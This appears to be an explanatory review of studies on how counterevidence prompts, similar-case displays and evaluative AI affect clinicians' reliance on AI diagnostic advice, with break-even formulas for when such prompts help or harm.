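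### Telling trusting doctors why the AI might be wrong

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) came closest to testing a counterevidence prompt. They recruited doctors online and gave each one 30 written cases about synthetic patients. For each case, the doctor chose one of four possible diagnoses, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, and chose again. The doctor then learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

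These ratings predicted what doctors did on the next case. When the AI contradicted them and was wrong, they switched to its answer 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time otherwise. When it contradicted them and was right, they rejected its answer 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise. Contrary evidence might therefore help most when trust is high and do harm when it's low.

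Srinivasan and Thomason had GPT-4o write one or two reasons why each possible answer might be wrong. One group of 20 doctors never saw these counter-explanations. A second group saw them with every recommendation, and a third group saw them only after rating their trust in the AI at 9 or 10. The researchers ran the same experiment with laypeople answering science questions, once with an AI whose confidence scores were accurate and once with an overconfident one.

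When people had high trust in the AI but had first disagreed with it, selective counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23%, depending on the setting, and raised final accuracy by 8 to 20%, compared with no counter-explanations. Both differences were statistically significant for the doctors and for both sets of laypeople. Total inappropriate reliance, the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, fell by 19 to 36%, so the counter-explanations didn't just make people reject whatever the AI suggested. The improvements were smaller across disagreements at all levels of trust.

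Counter-explanations seemed to help less when they came with every recommendation, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. Among laypeople with the overconfident AI, constant counter-explanations led to worse decisions at high trust than no counter-explanations did. But the significance tests compared selective use only with no counter-explanations, so it is uncertain whether doctors do better with selective use than with constant use.

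Another weakness of the comparison is that doctors rated their trust after they had begun using their version of the system, which may have affected the ratings. The doctors who gave a 9 or 10 may therefore have differed between groups, even though the researchers had assigned the groups at random. The numbers were also small. Each group of 20 doctors made 600 diagnoses. If the doctors and the AI made their mistakes independently, they would have disagreed in about 270 of these cases, and only some of those disagreements occurred when trust was high.

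Doubting the AI was fairly safe because it was right 71% of the time, while the doctors were right 74% of the time on their own. If we again assume that the AI and the doctors made mistakes independently, the doctor would have been right in about 48% of disagreements and the AI in about 41%. If the AI had been much more accurate, encouraging doctors to keep their own answers would have made them miss more correct diagnoses.

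Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. In a companion experiment, people who received explanations supporting the AI's answer had to wait 15 seconds before they could respond. If the researchers used the same delay for counter-explanations, they can't attribute the whole effect to the reasons given. In a further experiment with laypeople, a 10-second pause at moments of high trust reduced over-reliance even though participants saw no contrary evidence.

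The experiment can't show whether counter-explanations prevent false confirmation, because the analysis left out cases where the doctor and the AI agreed from the start. False confirmation would have been rare anyway, because when the simulated AI was wrong, it picked one of the three wrong diagnoses at random and so would have shared a doctor's mistake in only about 2.5% of cases. With a real system, the same symptom may well mislead both the doctor and the AI.

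The companion experiment addressed the opposite problem, under-reliance, and found that explanations supporting the AI's answer reduced it when doctors' trust was 4 or lower. Doctors who received supporting explanations at low trust and counter-explanations at high trust had the best results of the four groups in that comparison. A counterevidence prompt addresses only over-reliance, since it gives a distrustful doctor no reason to reconsider a correct recommendation.

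To use either kind of explanation selectively, hospital software would need an estimate of how much a doctor trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from earlier cases, for example from how often the AI had recently been right. Their best estimate correlated at 0.51 with the trust people reported, and none of their methods reliably identified moments of high trust. Doctors could rate their own trust instead, but the doctors in the experiment did so just after learning the correct diagnosis, which in practice they may not learn for weeks, if at all.

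### Similar X-rays with different answers

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Let Me Think!*, used evidence about the AI's past performance instead of reasons about the patient. In a study of orthopaedic X-ray diagnosis, they showed the AI's advice alongside two earlier cases that closely resembled the current one. The AI had given the same advice in both cases but had been right in only one. The images came with heat maps. Accuracy didn't improve significantly, although more experienced users valued the display highly.

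One possible reason is that every recommendation, correct or not, came with one earlier case the AI had got right and one it had got wrong. Readers could see from the second case that the AI could be wrong about such an image, but not whether it was wrong about this one. To judge that, they had to work out which earlier case the new X-ray resembled in the ways that mattered.

In a second study, *Never tell me the odds*, the same group (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) removed the recommendation. They asked ten spine specialists and six orthopaedic residents to look for broken vertebrae in 18 X-rays. After each reader gave a first answer, the software showed three similar X-rays with known diagnoses, two that matched the reader's answer and one with the opposite diagnosis. The opposite case was meant to raise the question, "What if you were wrong?" The readers then gave a final answer.

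| First answer | Final answer | Number of readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 222 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 |

Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.53). That p-value comes from a test meant for unrelated sets of answers, but the first and final answers came from the same readers looking at the same X-rays. A more suitable test, which uses only the 16 changed answers, gives a p-value of about 0.21, so chance could still explain the result. The researchers estimated that confirming an effect this small would take about 6,000 decisions.

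The readers rarely changed their answers, but they seemed to do so mostly when they were wrong. They gave up 11 of their 61 wrong answers (18%) and 5 of their 227 right ones (2%). However, no group looked at the X-rays twice without seeing the similar cases, so the readers might have corrected some of these mistakes anyway.

The published detection rates also imply that missed fractures fell only from 14 to 13 with the corrections, while false alarms fell from 47 to 42. Cabitza and colleagues consider a missed fracture much more serious, because the patient may go untreated, whereas further imaging would usually reveal a false alarm.

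Six of the ten specialists became more accurate, but none of the residents did. The specialists had more mistakes to correct, since they started at 76% accuracy and the residents at 83%, so this difference doesn't necessarily show that people need experience to use contrary evidence. The residents still rated the similar cases as more useful than the specialists did, so whether users like such tools may be a poor measure of whether the tools help them.

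When readers' confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell. Some became more confident without changing their answer. The choice of cases may have contributed to this, because two of the three always agreed with the reader's first answer, even though the display was meant to make readers consider the opposite.

The contrary cases could also mislead. One X-ray had a fracture that was hard to see, and the most similar images in the collection had none. Another had no fracture, but its closest match did. Two X-rays can look alike because the patients have similar builds or the images were taken from similar angles, and neither is strong evidence of whether a bone is broken.

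### An AI that criticises the doctor's diagnoses and its own

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave doctors a fuller critique. They tested a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each, they listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, then gave a final diagnosis and next steps.

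Twenty-seven doctors could read the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using ordinary reference sources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could then revise. In both groups, the AI could produce a table that combined the doctor's diagnoses with its own, showed where they disagreed, and summarised the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The AI was supposed to show this table automatically to the doctors who answered first, but left it out in 10% of their cases. The other 27 doctors could choose to see it.

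| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The scores without AI are for the first answers of the 43 doctors, given before they consulted it. Doctors scored significantly higher with both ways of using the AI. The difference between 82% and 85% was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher than those who saw it second, by 8.9 percentage points.

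Seeing the AI's answers first may have worked better because early advice has more influence, and this AI usually gave better answers than the doctors. The AI may also have become less useful after reading the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's diagnoses with the doctor's in 58 cases. When the AI had read the doctor's answers first, its list included all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had worked independently. The researchers had told the AI to disregard the doctor's opinion at that stage, but the difference suggests that it often didn't. An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is probably less likely to suggest one the doctor has missed.

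Among doctors who had answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 falls were by only one point out of four. But Everett and colleagues point out that judging the system's safety requires knowing how often such changes would hurt a patient.

None of this shows that the critique caused the improvement, because every doctor with access to the AI could also see its diagnoses. The best available comparison is with a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues that used the same cases. Doctors in that trial could use an ordinary chatbot but didn't improve significantly. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to their customised system. However, 32% of the participants in the earlier trial were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% of those in Everett's trial. The new system also made doctors paste in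 the whole case, and the complete analysis they received may have helped them even without the criticism.

A trial could separate these explanations by giving every doctor the same AI diagnoses and adding the conflicting evidence for only half of them. It would also need cases where the AI was wrong, since even an uncritical doctor will do well by following an AI that is usually right.

### Evidence on every option, without a recommendation

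Tests of evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each possible answer but makes no recommendation, have produced conflicting results. The tests with detailed results involved laypeople doing non-medical tasks.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's recommendation and how strongly each feature counted for or against it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the recommendation. A third group, called evaluative AI, saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels.

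| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence only | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Gave a different answer when the AI was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score measures how close people's stated probabilities are to what turns out to be true:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability someone gives to an answer, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer scores 0.04 if it's right and 0.64 if it's wrong.

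People using evaluative AI had significantly better Brier scores than people using either alternative, and they took no longer. Hiding the recommendation probably explains why they over-relied on the AI less, because the evidence-only group followed its mistakes just as rarely. Seeing evidence on every price helped people make better use of the AI when it was right.

People who saw the AI's recommendation could also see which features counted against it, but they still gave the AI's wrong answer in 74% of cases. Contrary evidence may be easy to overlook when it appears beside a clear recommendation and people don't have to respond to it. A prompt that requires a response might therefore help, though the experiment didn't test one.

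The AI was wrong about half of the houses, far more often than a useful diagnostic system should be. If it had been wrong about only one in ten, the rise in under-reliance would probably have outweighed the fall in over-reliance.

The evidence could also be wrong. In a follow-up, 95 other people judged the same houses and explained their choices. For one expensive house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone in the evaluative AI group chose medium. Hiding the recommendation didn't protect them, because the evidence favored the wrong answer as clearly as a recommendation would have.

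*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. In the study, 375 people in Germany saw 20 facts about each of four individuals, such as age and education, and judged how likely each was to earn more than the median income. People in the evaluative AI group could click one button for evidence in favour of a high income and another for evidence against it.

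| | Brier score | Average time per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation with evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

Someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25, only slightly worse than the evaluative AI group. The differences in score between the five groups were not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that the effect of evaluative AI, compared with no AI, was between an improvement of 0.01 and a worsening of 0.07. A substantial benefit is therefore unlikely in a task like this one.

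The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results. Le and colleagues had no group without AI, so they showed only that evaluative AI was better than two other ways of presenting the same system. In Kornowicz's experiment, 44% of the participants working without the AI made better estimates than it did, so many participants had little to gain from its advice. His participants had to click to see the evidence, whereas Le and colleagues' house-price experiment showed some of it from the start.

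Neither result can be applied directly to doctors, who can use specialist knowledge to challenge the AI's evidence. A dermatologist can look at a mole and see that the software has misjudged its border, whereas a layperson who learns that someone works part-time can only guess what this means for their income. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets the user upload a magnified image of a skin lesion, select a possible diagnosis and see the evidence for and against it. Kornowicz noted later that year that the tool had not yet been tested empirically.

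### Making people think before they accept advice

Most of these designs build on an earlier idea, the cognitive forcing function, which makes users think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one with fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them.

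Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people seldom examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. They tried three ways to interrupt this habit. Some participants had to choose an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and a third had no AI.

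The three forcing functions together reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. According to Kornowicz, overall performance was no better than with ordinary explanations.

People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, finding them harder to use and liking and trusting them less. By contrast, about 95% of the doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues said they would use the system in their daily work. Those doctors had volunteered for a study of AI, so they were probably well disposed towards it, and the system also did much of the critical work for them. A counterevidence prompt leaves that work to the doctor, so it may meet more resistance than systems that supply the evidence.

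Forcing functions also helped participants who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, more on average than other participants. If the same is true of doctors, a counterevidence prompt might do least for those most inclined to accept a recommendation without thinking about it.

None of the three designs asked people for evidence against the AI's suggestion. The experiment supports making users pause or commit to an answer, but not asking them any particular question as they do.

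### Noticing evidence, changing a decision and improving it

Few of these experiments measured whether people noticed the contrary evidence, and a change in their decisions, or the lack of one, doesn't show whether they did.

Kornowicz recorded clicks in his evaluative AI group, where 57 of 91 people opened the evidence for and against in all four rounds, usually clicking the second button within seconds of the first. He describes their engagement as superficial, but the clicks show only that most people had both sides on the screen, not how carefully they read them. In their written accounts, people without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the individuals they were judging, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative AI group. The evaluative AI group may have relied on the software's summary instead of looking at the facts themselves, or they may simply have written about the AI rather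 than the facts.

Everett and colleagues graded the evidence that doctors wrote for and against each diagnosis. The grades differed by only 0.4 percentage points between doctors who saw the AI's analysis first and those who saw it second, yet those who saw it first made better final decisions. A doctor's list of contrary findings may therefore be a poor guide to the quality of the final decision.

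Doctors sometimes noticed the AI's errors. In one of the trial's cases, the AI said the patient had a fever, and a doctor objected that the case didn't say so. The recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold for a fever, and the AI accepted the correction. Everett and colleagues leave doctors' reactions to such errors for future research, so this example doesn't show how often doctors caught them.

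Doctors changed their decisions much more often in some studies than in others. After seeing similar X-rays, the orthopaedists changed 16 of 288 answers, or about 6%. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps changed in 64 of 146 cases, or about 44%. The orthopaedists had only two possible answers and received no advice, while the other doctors could revise several parts of their answers and adopt the AI's diagnosis. Even so, the contrast suggests that doctors are more likely to change a diagnosis when they have an alternative than when they only have a reason to doubt it.

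In both studies, more changes were improvements than mistakes. But the doctors in Everett's trial could improve by copying a better answer without weighing any evidence against their own. A higher score is good for the patient, but it is weak evidence that counterevidence prompts work, because such a prompt wouldn't give the doctor an answer to copy.

An unchanged decision can also be correct. Of the 272 answers the orthopaedists kept, 222 were correct. Some orthopaedists may have studied the opposite case carefully, found that it differed from their patient's X-ray in an important way, and therefore kept their diagnosis. Others may not have looked at it. Their final answers would be the same, so researchers would need a record of what the orthopaedists compared to distinguish the two groups.

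## When does the prompt do more harm than good?

When a prompt leads a clinician to doubt an AI recommendation, the clinician may correct an error or make one. Making one becomes more likely the more often the recommendations are right, so a prompt that improves decisions with a mediocre AI system can worsen them with an excellent one.

### The break-even condition

Consider the recommendations that clinicians would accept without a prompt. Let $a$ be the share of these that are right, $r$ the share of the wrong ones that the prompt corrects, and $l$ the share of the right ones that it leads clinicians to drop for a wrong diagnosis. For each recommendation, the average change in correct diagnoses is

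$$\text{net gain} = (1-a)r - a\,l$$

This is positive only if

$$\frac{r}{l} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If 70% of accepted recommendations are right, the prompt must correct wrong ones at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it overturns right ones to prevent more errors than it causes. At 90% the factor is 9, and at 98% it is 49. In the skin-cancer data from Wies and colleagues, the factor is about five because 84% of the AI answers that clinicians chose as their final answers were right.

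Suppose a prompt corrects 20% of wrong recommendations, spoils 2% of right ones and takes 30 seconds to answer. For every 1,000 accepted recommendations, it would have these effects:

| Accepted recommendations that are right | Errors corrected | Right diagnoses lost | Net gain | Time spent per error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 14 | +46 | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | +2 | 25 minutes |
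| 98% | 4 | 20 | −16 | 125 minutes |

These rates are invented, but they aren't pessimistic. When Cabitza and colleagues showed orthopaedists similar X-rays, the orthopaedists made 11 good changes and 5 bad ones, which puts the rate of good changes at about 8 times the rate of bad ones. A prompt with that ratio would stop helping on balance once 89% of accepted recommendations were right.

When an AI system is more accurate, the prompt has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to put at risk. If the AI is right 98% of the time, even a prompt that corrected every error would do more harm than good if it also turned slightly more than 2% of the right answers into wrong ones. The prompt may also become less effective as the AI improves, because the remaining errors are probably the ones clinicians find hardest to notice.

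### When one mistake is worse than the other

The calculation so far treats every wrong diagnosis as equally harmful. If $B$ is the benefit of correcting a wrong recommendation and $C$ the harm of dropping a right one, the condition becomes

$$\frac{r}{l} > \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{C}{B}$$

Suppose an AI system attributes patients' chest pain to a strained muscle and is right 98% of the time. A doctor who doubts a correct diagnosis will order some unnecessary tests, while a doctor who accepts an incorrect one may send home someone with a heart attack. If the second mistake is 20 times as harmful as the first, the required factor falls from 49 to about 2.5, and a constant prompt might be worthwhile.

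The same weighting works against the prompt when the AI correctly names the dangerous disease. If the AI suggests a heart attack and is right 90% of the time, and its wrong recommendations lead only to unnecessary tests, the factor rises from 9 to 180. So the prompt is easier to justify when the recommendation is reassuring. One exception is the earlier patient with an aortic dissection, because the AI wrongly suggested another dangerous disease and the treatment for it could have harmed him.

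Someone has to choose the figure of 20, and people will disagree about it. But a hospital that shows the prompt with every recommendation is also making a choice, which is to treat reassuring and alarming diagnoses alike.

### Clinicians who override good advice

Counterevidence prompts are based on the assumption that clinicians accept too much of what AI offers. A trial run in late 2023 gave an early sign that they might also use too little of it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

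The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own. A physician who asked a poor question may never have received a good answer, so the trial doesn't show that the physicians saw better answers and rejected them. The model is also long out of date. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement in physicians' performance, and other work suggests larger benefits when physicians also receive training in AI.

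More recent studies have recorded rejections directly. The dermatologists Küper and colleagues tested in 2025 usually rejected advice that would have corrected them. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), Yi, Chae and colleagues asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to diagnose 100 ear images, first alone and then, three months later, with an AI system's answers. The AI alone got the main diagnosis right 95% of the time.

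| | Right without AI | Right with AI | Right when they rejected the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 8 of 48 |

Every group improved, but none did better than the AI alone. The last column covers cases where the clinician's first answer differed from the AI's. Clinicians rejected the AI's answer in 104 of these cases and were wrong in 71. The AI was right in at least 55 of those 71. It misread five images, so the 13 clinicians received 65 wrong recommendations in total. They followed 16 of these after first disagreeing and correctly rejected 33, which leaves at most 16 cases where a clinician could have rejected a wrong AI answer and still been wrong.

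By contrast, when clinicians gave up their own answer for the AI's, they ended up right in 379 cases and wrong in 16. To break even, a prompt shown at that moment would have had to correct wrong answers at about 24 times the rate at which it turned right answers into wrong ones.

This was a favourable test for the AI. Yi and colleagues used only images on which two experienced otologists had fully agreed, which probably removed many difficult ones. The AI-assisted reading always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In 33 cases, clinicians dropped a correct first answer even though the AI agreed with it. Yi and colleagues attribute this to ordinary variation between readings. Anyone measuring $l$ therefore needs a comparison group without the prompt, or they will blame the prompt for changes that would have happened anyway.

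Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a recent *JAMA* essay in which Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians, having a physician correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Adding AI helped when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with AI didn't outperform AI alone.

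These comparisons concern whether a physician should be involved in the decision at all, not whether to prompt one who already is. But they suggest that where the AI is clearly better, anything that gives the physician's doubts more weight is risky. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases and that a few recent studies found physicians did as well as AI or better, including on cases with atypical features. Two of its co-authors also have financial interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

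### Why rare errors still matter

One reply is that an AI system that is wrong 2% of the time still harms people, and that clinicians may miss its errors because its record is good. This may have happened in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

This is a good reason to want a safeguard, but it doesn't show that a constant prompt is a good one. The formula already includes the harm of a rare, grave error as a large $B$. The prompt can still do more harm than good if it rarely catches such errors, or if it turns too many correct diagnoses of equally serious diseases into wrong ones.

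Another reply is that clinicians remain responsible for the diagnosis. Most of the German general practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* took this view, and one said of the AI's answers, "I make the decision." Three also admitted to cases where an AI system's output had risked strongly influencing them. A doctor who has to answer for a diagnosis needs to be able to say why it fits the patient, and a counterevidence prompt can help with that. But doctors are also responsible when they reject correct advice. That responsibility is a reason to check recommendations in a way that benefits patients, which may not mean questioning all of them.

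### Second opinions that spread doubt too widely

Contrary advice can reduce over-reliance without improving decisions. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 people online to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI system's answers, 15 of which were right. Three of the four groups also saw another person's answer to each review, which matched the AI's about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

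In all three groups, people followed the AI's wrong answers less often than people who saw only the AI, but they also rejected its right answers more often. Both effects were strongest where the other person disagreed most. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, over-reliance had to fall three times as much as under-reliance rose to keep overall accuracy the same. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

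In a second experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues presented the extra opinion as coming from either a person or another AI system. The stated source made no significant difference. In two of the four versions, accuracy was significantly lower than with the AI alone.

The second opinions did harm mainly by contradicting the AI when it was right. They also came without reasons, so people couldn't tell whether the disagreement had any basis. A counterevidence prompt asks for a finding that the clinician can check, which may help clinicians doubt the AI more selectively. That could improve the ratio of $r$ to $l$, but nobody seems to have measured it.

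### Explanations that argue against the user

If a tool asks clinicians for their own diagnosis first and then has the AI explain why its answer is better, the explanation may persuade them to accept the AI's answer rather than compare the two diagnoses.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested something similar with 628 laypeople, who chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. A participant who chose resistance training for her would read that it might build more muscle but that pilates would do more for her flexibility. Other participants saw the AI's suggestion from the start, with only reasons in its favour.

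People who chose first and then read the comparison followed the AI's wrong suggestions 59% of the time, compared with 58% for people who saw only the supporting reasons. Earlier research had found that choosing first reduces over-reliance, so Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the comparisons "seemed more persuasive" because they explained why the person's own choice was inferior. This is plausible but untested, because no group chose first and then read an ordinary explanation.

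People who received the comparison after choosing also felt less competent and less free to decide than those who saw a comparison beforehand. This is evidence against adding a paragraph in which the AI defends its answer after the clinician has responded to the prompt. It isn't direct evidence against the counterevidence prompt itself, which asks for evidence against the AI's answer rather than the user's.

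### Time, routine answers and extra tests

How much a 30-second prompt matters depends on how long the task takes. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 took a median of 519 seconds per case, so the prompt would have added about 6% to that time. The clinicians who diagnosed ear images took a median of 3 seconds per image, with or without AI, so the prompt would have made each image take 11 times as long. Few studies have measured how much time contrary advice adds. In the first film-review experiment, second opinions that often contradicted the AI made people significantly slower, though the effect was small.

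Clinicians who see the same question with every patient may start typing "none" without thinking. No study seems to have measured how often this happens with a counterevidence prompt. If it did happen, both $r$ and $l$ would fall towards zero, so the prompt would neither correct nor spoil diagnoses but would still take time. It could also do harm indirectly, because anyone reading the record might assume that somebody had looked for contrary evidence. Demanding a longer list isn't a safe remedy, since asking for ten reasons made Sanna's students more certain of the outcome they were meant to question.

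A hospital could look for routine answers by checking how quickly clinicians respond, how often they repeat the same words, and whether they examine or test the patient afterwards. The last check would be the most informative, because a doctor who has already looked for counterevidence can reasonably answer "none" quickly.

Extra testing is the opposite problem, and measured data on it also seem to be missing. Suppose 98% of accepted recommendations are right, and the prompt leads doctors to order one more test each for 100 patients, about two of whom have a wrong diagnosis. If the test exposes 90% of wrong diagnoses but also casts doubt on 10% of right ones, it will expose about two errors and raise about ten false alarms. Doctors would probably do better than this example, which assumes they choose patients without regard to who has the wrong diagnosis. But because false alarms could outnumber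 the errors found, a trial should count the tests that follow a prompt and the harm they cause, as well as the final diagnoses.

### Asking only when there is a reason

A system can be accurate overall but much less accurate for some patients. Suppose that out of 1,000 accepted recommendations, 950 concern typical patients and are right 99.5% of the time, while 50 concern unusual patients and are right 70% of the time. Overall, 98% are right, which would require a factor of 49. For the unusual patients, the required factor is only 2.3, and their 50 recommendations contain about three quarters of all the errors. Using the prompt only for these 50 would take a twentieth of the time and provide most of the benefit.

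Those patients are difficult to identify in advance. Qazi and colleagues tested a possible signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They randomly assigned 72 physicians with training in AI to two groups. Everyone diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light.

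According to their registry entry, Qazi and colleagues planned to set the light by averaging how confident three language models from different companies were in the recommendation. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. For example, if ChatGPT were usually right 80% of the time and the models gave ratings of 60%, 70% and 80%, the average of 70% would turn the light red.

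The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or considerable. Because the score combines cases with sound and flawed advice, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from resisting errors. Half of the recommendations were flawed, so doubting one carried an unusually low risk of rejecting sound advice. If physicians had accepted all of them, the break-even factor would have been 1. The result therefore doesn't show that the same warnings would help with an AI that is right 98% of the time.

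The errors may also have been easier to detect than natural ones. The researchers had inserted them, so a model checking the advice could flag something that it wouldn't have written itself. When a model makes its own mistake, other models may well make the same one, and the light could be green despite the error.

This was a test of a warning, not a counterevidence prompt. A red light signals that something may be wrong but doesn't prompt the physician to consider what finding would reveal it. The two could be combined so that a red light triggers a question directing the physician to the patient's findings.

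To see what this might achieve, suppose a signal flags 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, and the prompt appears only when it does. At 98%, the required factor falls from 49 to 7, because the signal removes most of the right recommendations from consideration. With the earlier rates of 20% and 2%, the results for 1,000 accepted recommendations would be:

| Accepted recommendations that are right | Prompts shown | Net gain with selective prompts | Net gain with constant prompts |
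|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 280 | +41 | +46 |
| 90% | 160 | +12 | +2 |
| 98% | 112 | +1 | −16 |

With the weakest AI, constant prompts correct 60 errors and selective prompts correct 42. The net gains are closer because constant prompts also turn 14 correct diagnoses into wrong ones, compared with one or two for selective prompts. Constant prompts take more than three times as long. With the best AI, constant prompts cause a clear net loss, while selective prompts have roughly no net effect. Even this estimate may be too optimistic, because a clinician who sees a red light might abandon correct answers more often than the 2% assumed here.

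Srinivasan and Thomason used the doctor's own trust in the AI to decide when to prompt. A designer could also let clinicians ask for a challenge when they want one. In a third experiment by Lu and colleagues, 336 people saw either no second opinions or only the ones they requested. Those who requested at least one over-relied on the AI less without rejecting more correct advice, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for a second opinion may also be more careful to begin with, and a clinician who is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to ask for one.

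Any of these rules will miss errors that nobody suspects, including those where the clinician, the AI and the models checking it all make the same mistake. Showing the prompt in a small random sample of unflagged cases would catch a few of these errors. If the software also withheld the prompt from a random share of flagged cases, the hospital could compare flagged cases with and without the prompt to estimate $r$ and $l$ for its own clinicians.

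The ear study suggests that the software should sometimes question the clinician's answer instead. Clinicians were wrong 4% of the time when they abandoned their first answer for the AI's, and 68% of the time when they rejected the AI's answer. With an AI that accurate, it may be better to ask a question when the clinician is about to override it, such as "Which finding fits your diagnosis better than the AI's?"
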